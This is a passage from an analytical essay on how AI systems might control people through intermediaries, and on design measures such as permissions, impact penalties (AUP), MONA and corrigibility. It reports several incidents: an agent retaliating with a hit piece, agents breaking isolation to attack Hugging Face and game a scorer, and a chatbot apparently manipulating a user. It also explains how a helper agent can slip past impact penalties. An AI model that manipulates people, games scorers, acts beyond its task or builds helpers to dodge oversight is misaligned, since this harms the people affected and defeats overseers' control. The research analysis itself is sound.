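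The agent put pressure on Shambaugh directly with its comment. Its post also gave strangers a reason to take its side, which made them potential intermediaries. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. Commenters generally did this where the agent's blog was linked directly, and less where they had read his account or the full discussion. Shambaugh didn't change his decision, and the maintainers later concluded that the improvement wasn't worth having. The agent published an apology.

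Other intermediaries distorted the story without any planner intending it. The technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with false quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

It is less clear who planned the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it in advance. The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included an instruction not to "stand down" when the agent was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

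Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI agent. He notes, as evidence for the first explanation, that the research and writing happened too quickly for a person. The evidence for the second is that nobody can verify the operator's story and that the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

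If the operator did order the attack, the agent was an intermediary, and its supposed independence now shields the operator from some of the blame. In Li's model, a newspaper shields a government in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) entry accordingly says the agent "allegedly" published the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans pretending to be agents, which is another reason for caution.

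The case became famous because it was so strange. Nobody seems to have counted the agents that had code rejected and did not retaliate, so we can't use this case to estimate how common such retaliation is.

### Agents recruiting other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

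Many of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Agents given such tasks attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

No single agent seems to have directed the attack. The closest to a leader was an agent called PHASEONE, which took over the work of the agent that had started the main message board. While it was active, PHASEONE sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it. But PHASEONE mostly organised earlier attempts to fool the scorer and was only a minor coordinator of the attack. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when the attack grew rapidly and other coordinators became more active.

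Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. Because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, it is unclear whether the remaining agents had depended on the coordinators. They also had less reason to continue, since the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

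Most agents that joined did so without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a breakthrough. A public message was enough because the agents already shared a goal, so its poster didn't need to persuade them individually.

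About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, so many might have behaved alike even without contact. This makes it hard to distinguish influence from coincidence, as the history of their mailboxes shows. As the message board grew crowded, one agent created a private mailbox, and another apparently had the same idea independently a few hours later. A third agent then looked inside somebody's mailbox, reasoned that the arrangement would be useful and set up its own. Only the third agent clearly imitated another, and it did so without being asked.

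Agents also coordinated without a leader, adjusting to one another under a shared rule. They agreed on ways to pause or veto an action, and one agent waited for objections before replacing a missing file that belonged to an absent colleague. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some training and evaluation runs, so training may partly explain why the agents readily cooperated and accepted assignments from strangers.

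The clearest evidence of one agent steering another comes from the earlier work on the scorer. PHASEONE tried to get other agents to run experiments that could reveal how the scorer worked but might make them fail their own tasks. It assigned some agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to volunteer. On 11 July, one volunteer, with help from several other agents, sent back a detail about the scorer that later agents used. PHASEONE was the planner, the recruiters were intermediaries and the volunteer was the target, so one AI agent indirectly controlled another outside a designed experiment.

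Recruiters sometimes pressed other agents hard. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, a recruiter told it that it had already ruined its own chances, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its word. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned a "gut" feeling against giving up its remaining time, but it seems to have decided that fairness required it to run the experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

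The recruiter wasn't hiding its aim, so this was persuasion rather than manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' definition. But its argument relied on the agents' shared, mistaken belief that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen its answer by forbidden means. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the volunteers probably had more to lose than anyone realised.

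Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something) and asked the other agents for their consent. The agents didn't pursue the idea. The email would have brought a human into the plan, which the agent in AISI's test did without asking anyone.

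The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI chose the period and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not test the main research model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

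The agents were already in the habit of communicating before the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI traced the origins of the breach to tests in May. Wijk and colleagues' agreement excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. METR regards that question as a central part of a full investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

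The records were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. The message counts and quotations are therefore more reliable than the classifications of why agents joined.

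### A chatbot and its user

*How AI Manipulates*, a case study on the discussion forum LessWrong, examines a conversation between a chatbot and one user. It argues that the chatbot used something like hypnotic suggestion, in repeated cycles, to plant a desire, memory, idea or belief in the user's mind. On this reading, the chatbot was the planner and acted on the user directly. The case study compares the technique with the "recovered" memories that people came to believe during the Satanic Panic, a wave of false accusations of ritual abuse in the 1980s and 1990s.

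One reader replied that this assumes a lot of intention. The chatbot might have found a story that seemed appealing, and the user might have wanted more of it. On that view, the two were playing make-believe, and the user forgot that it was a game. The case study's author answered that the disagreement with this reader was probably a deeper one about how language models work.

A single transcript can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect much the same conversation under either. Carroll and colleagues would ask whether an objective such as "plant this belief" compactly describes what the system does across many people and settings, which one conversation can't show. Transcripts of how such episodes begin are also hard to obtain, so we have little reason to think this one is typical. It would help to see how the same chatbot responds when users resist the story or ask it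 to stop.

The same author's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* draws on a larger collection of cases, in which a chatbot adopts a persona that the user helps to sustain. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o, the model that Sabour and colleagues used in their experiment. Often the persona guided the user through setting it up on another company's model, which made the user an intermediary who carried the persona from one system to another.

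The essay points out that biological parasites needn't intend anything, and the same could be true of these personas. A persona that gets its users to copy it will become more common than one that doesn't, even if neither has a plan. Selection acted similarly on the recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

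## What the models imply for the design of AI systems

The agent in AISI's test needed a maintainer's approval to change the open-source project's code, so it tried to win over the maintainer. Restricting what a system may do can give it a reason to look for someone without that restriction. Designers can also restrict which people and agents a system deals with, penalise it for changing the world, or train it so that it gains nothing by changing people. Each approach fits a different model of control, but none fully constrains a planner that works through others.

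### Limits on the system's own actions

Most AI agents already have permissions that determine which files they can open, which programs they can run and how much money they can spend. These permissions are a good defence against direct control.

A planner that loses one option takes the best one left. Suppose Tess's vote is worth 10 to Paul. Forging her ballot would work 90% of the time, so that plan is worth 9. Going through Ivan works 56% of the time, as in the earlier example, so it is worth 5.6. Openly making an honest case to Tess works 40% of the time, so it is worth 4. If somebody locks the ballot box, Paul goes through Ivan. The lock lowers the value of his best plan by 3.4, but he now influences Tess in a way she may never notice. Honesty becomes his best option only if going through Ivan is also worth less than 4.

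Permissions also usually apply to whoever performs the action. An assistant that can't pay invoices can ask an employee who can, just as Paul can get the clerk to record Tess as a yes. A company can partly prevent this by applying the rule to the result instead. If every large payment requires two people to each check the invoice, it matters less who asked for the payment. But this also slows down legitimate payments, and a planner can still deceive both people.

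A system becomes less useful as its list of permitted actions gets shorter. If it may do only what its users would recognise, it can't offer them anything they hadn't thought of. In Conitzer's memoirs, a rule like this kept the humans from developing the antifungal that the ants needed.

### Limits on contact

A planner that steers by feedback has to keep observing its target and acting on it, so designers can weaken it by limiting contact, as the defenders in *Worm* do when they count the minutes people spend near the Simurgh. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed, the AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters, which is some evidence that this works on real systems. But the systems also made fewer factual claims under those limits, so an honest adviser would have been able to tell people less.

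Spacing out a planner's contacts with its target makes it harder for the planner to steer by feedback. If the planner's errors double every day, as in the earlier illustration, moving from daily to weekly contact means it must measure its target 64 times as precisely to keep the same control. Spacing offers little protection to someone whose single vote or signature is all the planner needs, because the planner needs no further contact once it has herded them past the threshold.

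Limits on contact usually count messages between the system and each person, but not what people pass on to each other. Suppose an assistant may mention a proposal to each employee only once. If twelve of Tess's colleagues each repeat it to her, she hears it twelve times. It would be better to limit how often the proposal reaches Tess, but somebody would have to know that all twelve colleagues were repeating the same source. Employees could help by saying when an argument came from the assistant. An organisation could also keep one adviser who doesn't use the assistant at all, since in the modelling one independent person close to the judge protected her better than several careless relays did.

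Contact between AI agents is hard to prevent, as the incidents at OpenAI and AISI showed. Isolating agents means cutting off their access to shared files, accounts and websites, and without these they are much less useful for research or office work. Even complete isolation wouldn't stop copies of the same model from independently having the same idea.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty doesn't depend on a list of forbidden actions or contacts. It lowers a system's reward according to how much the system changes the world, by whatever means. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein gave the general form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017):

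U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. There is an upper limit on u but not on R, so the system can't justify an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

This leaves the problem of measuring impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

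Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The method is appealing because designers don't have to list everything the agent mustn't damage. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint affects every goal that involves a clean floor. An action with large side effects will therefore usually change how well the agent can achieve some of the auxiliary goals, even if the designers chose those goals without thinking of vases or paint.

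Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent that could simulate the future avoided all three. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and didn't interfere with a moving pallet. They used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but as few as five were enough to make the agent careful. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similar results in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that appear and vanish by simple rules.

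The off-switch test is the most relevant to controlling people. An agent can't achieve anything once it is off, so avoiding shutdown greatly improves its prospects for almost every goal. AUP penalises an agent for disabling the switch because it counts improvements as well as losses. A version that counted only losses disabled the switch. The same reasoning suggests that AUP would penalise an agent for talking somebody out of switching it off, since its prospects would improve just as much, though the penalty would be as large for a truthful warning as for a lie.

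The basic formula can give too small a penalty for slow effects. Suppose a timer will switch an agent off after two steps unless the agent disables it, and the agent's only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.996. If the agent disables the timer now, it can expect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the timer on the next step, so it can expect 249. The penalty is the difference between these totals, which is 1, although the agent has gained nearly 250 compared with letting the shutdown happen.

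To fix this, Turner and colleagues had the agent simulate doing nothing for several more steps before making the comparison. In their tests, the agent looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. An agent that works through people would have to look much further ahead. If Ivan won't see Tess until next week, a simulation that stops on Friday will miss his effect on her vote, and a longer one would also need an accurate model of both of them.

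Impact penalties can also make an agent useless. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the agent's prospects for every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, and the agent never reached it when λ was above 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that penalizing improvements as well as losses can keep an agent from making desirable changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a similar penalty on a language model playing a text adventure game. A loose setting cut ethical violations by about 40% without lowering the score, while a strict one lowered the score by about a quarter.

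### Power held by a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong pointed out that an agent can therefore avoid the penalty by building a helper, which he calls a subagent, and giving it the power.

This example uses invented numbers and treats the whole task as one decision. An assistant earns 1 if it clears all of a company's unpaid invoices. With its ordinary access it can clear 60% of them and earn 0.6. With the administrator's password it could clear them all. The designers have given it three auxiliary goals, such as sending as many emails as possible, and set λ to 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests. If the assistant does nothing, it could score 10 on each auxiliary goal, so the scale is 30.

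| What the assistant does | What it could then score on each auxiliary goal | Penalty / Scale | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with its ordinary access | 11 | 3/30 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.53 |
| Takes the password | 40 | 90/30 = 3 | 1 − 2.01 = −1.01 |
| Starts a helper that takes the password and obeys orders | 40 | 90/30 = 3 | 1 − 2.01 = −1.01 |
| Starts a helper that takes the password and ignores orders | 10 | 0/30 = 0 | 1 |

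Without a helper, the penalty works as intended, and the assistant uses only its ordinary access. The penalty also works if the helper is obedient, because the assistant could order it to send emails, so the helper's power counts as the assistant's own. But if the helper ignores orders, the assistant is no more powerful than before and incurs no penalty, even though the company now has a program that holds the administrator's password and obeys no one.

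The helper might still affect the assistant's prospects by hindering or helping it. Armstrong's solution is to program the helper to hinder or help the assistant just enough to keep those prospects the same. Once the helper is running, the assistant can remain idle, so comparing each of its actions with doing nothing always gives zero.

In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot has to press a blue button. The short way takes 9 turns but passes close to a red button, and the robot is penalized for getting into a better position to press the red one. The long way takes 28 turns and avoids the penalty. The robot can instead build a helper that takes the short way and never presses the red button. This is worthwhile if building it takes fewer than 19 turns. If each turn's delay reduces the reward by 5%, the long way is worth 0.24, and building a helper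 in five turns is worth 0.49.

The helper can also be a person. Suppose the assistant persuades the human administrator to clear the invoices, but the administrator wouldn't do anything else it asked. The assistant's ability to send emails hasn't changed, so AUP again gives it no penalty. AUP would penalize a planner that acquired followers like the Mule's, who would do whatever it wanted, but might not penalize one that recruited people for a single purpose, which is how Paul uses Ivan and probably how most people use intermediaries.

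### Proposed repairs

One possible fix is to simulate a period of doing nothing after each action, as Turner and colleagues did for slow effects. A commenter on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that this could detect a helper if the designers chose suitable auxiliary goals. For example, one goal could reward reaching any state of the world except the starting one. A helper that did anything would change the state, so the planner would be penalized for building it.

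Armstrong replied that designers would need a general way to recognise a helper, which he thinks may be impossible. The commenter answered that designers need only recognise the starting state. Armstrong's other objection, that the penalty for building a helper would have to be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely, seems stronger. Designers who want a useful agent have to allow some impact, and a clever helper may be able to keep the measured impact below that of ordinary work.

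Even if the simulation catches the helper's actions, it misses what the helper has gained the power to do. Armstrong shows that, when applied to the helper, a rule against gaining an ability only forbids using it. The helper in the invoice example might never delete a file, but it would keep a password that lets it delete them all.

Another repair is to measure changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's abilities. An earlier proposal, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", penalizes differences between the expected values of a huge number of variables and what they would have been if the agent had never acted. Armstrong finds that using a helper does not affect this penalty, because a change counts whoever causes it. But in Turner and colleagues' conveyor-belt test, agents that used the same baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back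 on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them. If the designers avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, the penalty again misses what the helper does.

A penalty on everybody's power would include the helper's power, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. A later proposal replaces the random auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. A helper that cancelled this penalty would have to stop the agent from getting better at its task, which would defeat the purpose of building the helper. Critics object that this version no longer protects anything unrelated to the task.

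None of these fixes closes the loophole in general, and Armstrong thinks the helper is the clearest case of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting itself. If the robot in his example first made itself unable to turn, it could walk past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer reach the button.

His examples show that the definition has a loophole, though not that a trained system would find it. But AI agents already delegate work to one another, and in the ExploitGym runs PHASEONE recruited others for experiments that could have made it fail its own task. A penalty that ignores what a helper can do would therefore be a poor choice for such agents.

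### Training without a reason to change people

Designers can also change what a system gains from using its abilities without limiting the abilities themselves. Path-specific objectives give no credit for effects that pass through a protected variable, such as Tess's preferences. MONA, the short-horizon training method described earlier, gives no credit for any later effect and relies on an overseer to judge the value of each action.

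MONA makes an assistant less likely to learn long plans, including most plans that use an intermediary. Suppose an assistant could spend a day winning Ivan's trust. It would lose 1 unit of reward from other work that day and gain 10 a week later, when Ivan persuades Tess. Ordinary training credits the day with 9, so the assistant learns to do it. MONA credits the day with −1 plus the overseer's estimate of its value. If the overseer sees no value in winning Ivan's trust, the assistant doesn't learn the plan. But if the overseer values good relations with Ivan at 3, without realising that they will lead to Ivan persuading Tess, the day earns 2 and the assistant learns to spend it that way.

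In the experiments by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, MONA kept a small model from gaming its reward, except in the version of the loan task where approval depended on a second model's decision. Designers who use MONA with people should therefore make sure approval doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the system's output. For example, an overseer who approves a sales message because customers liked it is rewarding the system for influencing customers.

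Selection can also bring long-term incentives back, as it did with Krueger and colleagues' recommenders. If a company trained ten assistants with MONA and kept the one with the highest sales over a quarter, it would be selecting for effects that the training was designed not to reward.

MONA's main drawback is that the system learns only behavior whose value its overseer can recognize in advance. In Heath's short training runs, the agent did its intended task far less often when the overseer was imperfect. MONA also doesn't remove the ability to plan, so a model that has already learned how people recruit allies could still explain it to a user who asked.

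### The requirement not to manipulate overseers

Designers will make mistakes however carefully they choose a system's incentives, so they also want to be able to correct the system after they have built it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is willing to accept correction. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues said such a system should let its programmers change it or shut it down, should not try to manipulate or deceive them, and should preserve their ability to correct it even when it builds new systems.

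Without the ban on manipulation, the other rules could accomplish very little. A system might leave its off-switch alone and always obey it, but talk its programmers out of ever wanting to use the switch. It would then be controlling their decision, in the sense used in the first section.

A rule against manipulating programmers also has to cover the people and systems that programmers listen to. An AI system could persuade the programmers' manager, or phrase its reports so that a second system leaves the worrying parts out of a summary. Soares and colleagues' condition on new systems would apply to a helper that the AI built, but not obviously to a person it recruited. The rule would have to prohibit manipulating anyone to change the overseers' decision.

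Banning all influence on overseers would be simpler, but it would also prevent the system from giving useful warnings. Suppose the programmers plan to shut down a system that is halfway through copying a hospital's records, and stopping now would corrupt the records. The system should tell them, even though this may change their minds about the shutdown. The requirement must therefore distinguish good advice from manipulation.

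### The case against a precise definition

A 2026 essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that people do draw this distinction but that it rests on a mistaken picture of how minds work, in which free choices have no causes. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, we say that the press was really Bob's doing. We trace an action back to the free choice that started it, and we call it manipulation if that choice was somebody else's. But people's decisions and deepest desires have causes in their biology, their circumstances and what others have told them.

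On this argument, the idea of manipulation becomes less useful as an observer gets better at predicting people. A capable AI system would predict that everything it says affects a person's wishes, so it would have no clear way to separate manipulation from other influence. Whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends partly on whether they like it. An AI system with a strong goal of its own and a rule against manipulating anyone might therefore slowly shift people's norms towards its goal while classifying each step as helpful advice.

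The essay then considers ways to define manipulation without this picture of free choice. One proposal, which Max Harms offered as a stopgap, penalises any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI system had done nothing. The essay objects that even true information can change what someone wants, though it later concedes that this may be an overstatement. Another proposal compares the person's conclusion with the one she would reach after unlimited reflection under good conditions. Such reflection may not have a definite result, and the essay doesn't identify a way to train a system to aim for it. Impact penalties don't help either, because good advice can change a person's goals as much as manipulation does.

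The strongest part of this case is the claim that a vague rule won't restrain a capable system that gains by stretching it. The claim that manipulation depends on uncaused choice is easier to dispute. The compatibilists discussed earlier could define manipulation as influence that prevents people from meeting the conditions for responsibility, such as responding to reasons. But Pereboom's Plum is a problem for that definition, because he still meets every condition when the neuroscientists manipulate him.

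A commenter on the essay gave a different reason to think that a precise concept exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole system would lose track of its goal. The commenter concluded that any capable mind must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another. The essay's author replied that human minds probably don't have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail. The commenter answered that people sometimes get so absorbed in a detail that they forget what it was for, but admitted that the argument doesn't suggest what the concept would be.

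How much the missing definition matters depends on what it would be used for. Researchers who want to compare systems can use Carroll and colleagues' definition and accept some disputed cases, as they do with other concepts in psychology. The essay's aim is a definition that would hold inside the motivations of a future AI system modelled on the human brain and far more capable than people, and it explicitly makes no claim about language models. A definition could be good enough for an experiment and still fail in the motivations of such a system.

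### Incentives and indifference to reasons

The incentive-based approach is meant to avoid the problem by not defining manipulation. A system that gets no credit for changing a person's preferences may still tell her things that change her mind, but it doesn't choose them for that effect.

The essay calls this close to what people intuitively want, but rejects it because it would make AI systems less useful. Its author thinks advanced AI systems will be most useful for working out important truths and explaining them to people. Explaining a difficult idea well requires noticing where the listener is confused and looking for a clearer way to put it, and a system that doesn't care what people end up believing would be bad at this. Designers could protect only preferences and let the system care about beliefs, but the two are hard to separate. For example, if Tess comes to believe that the proposal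 will bankrupt the committee, she will no longer want it.

This objection is serious for an AI teacher or scientific adviser, but much less so for a video app or a shopping assistant, which can do its job without trying to change people's tastes.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation in a way that could distinguish the good explainer from the manipulator. On this definition, manipulation is influence that aims at a goal by a method that wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the target. The manipulator uses whatever works and doesn't care whether it shows people why they should do something. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections is manipulating them, on this definition. The good explainer also wants a particular result, but chooses words because they make the reasons clear.

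Klenk's definition concerns the planner's choice of means, so it doesn't depend on whether the target's will is uncaused. It also doesn't require intent. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whatever its individual designers intended. YouTube's recommender selects videos for engagement, without checking whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

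The definition also works for intermediaries. If Paul sends Ivan because Ivan understands the budget and can explain it to Tess, the choice of Ivan serves to reveal reasons. But if Paul sends him because Tess finds him hard to refuse, Paul is manipulating her, even if everything Ivan says is true. Ivan might be sincere in both cases, so checking what he says wouldn't reveal the difference.

Turning this into a test is harder. Klenk suggests comparing the means a system chose with the means it would have chosen if its aim were to reveal reasons. Suppose an assistant can send one of two messages about the proposal. Message A persuades 60% of readers and leaves 20% able to state the proposal's main cost. Message B persuades 50% and leaves 80% able to state it. An assistant that sends A is putting persuasion ahead of reasons. If B did better on both measures, testers couldn't tell from the assistant's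 choice of B which it put first, since the politician in Klenk's example would send B too. They would then have to vary the audience and see whether the assistant switched to a misleading message as soon as that message persuaded more people.

Klenk acknowledges that he still has to specify what revealing a reason involves, and that his definition might count too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Whether readers can state the main cost is only one rough measure of whether they have seen the reasons, and a system trained on it might learn to make readers recite the cost without weighing it. His view still gives designers something to reward other than agreement. For example, they could reward a teaching system when students can explain both sides of a question, regardless of which side the students end up on.

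### Matching the measures to the models

Some design measures, such as path-specific objectives, have a proof behind them but lack evidence that they work on people. In the table below, "proof" means a proof about a mathematical model, and "analogy" means that applying the result requires assuming that people or AI systems behave like the model. The entry for AUP combines grid-world results with Armstrong's constructed counterexample.

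| Model of control | Design measure | What the pairing rests on | What can go wrong with an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that takes the shortest route (stories) | Permissions | Analogy | Somebody with permission acts for the system |
| Steering by feedback (control theory) | Fewer contacts | Analogy | Other people repeat the message |
| Persuasion by the number of claims (experiments) | Shorter and slower messages | Experiment with people | Nobody limits what recruits say |
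| Messages through a chain (game theory) | An independent adviser near the target | Proof, for rational agents | The adviser loses independence |
| Growth in the agent's own power (AUP) | Impact penalty | Experiment in grid worlds; proof by counterexample that it can fail | An independent helper holds the power |
| Reward that depends on people's preferences (causal diagrams) | Path-specific objective | Proof; experiment with simulated users | The designers leave the intermediary out of the diagram |
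| Reward for the later effects of a plan (causal diagrams) | MONA | Proof; experiment with a small language model | Approval depends on the intermediary's reaction |
| Means chosen without regard to reasons (Klenk) | Reward for revealing reasons | Analogy with how people judge one another | The intermediary is sincere, so the words look innocent |
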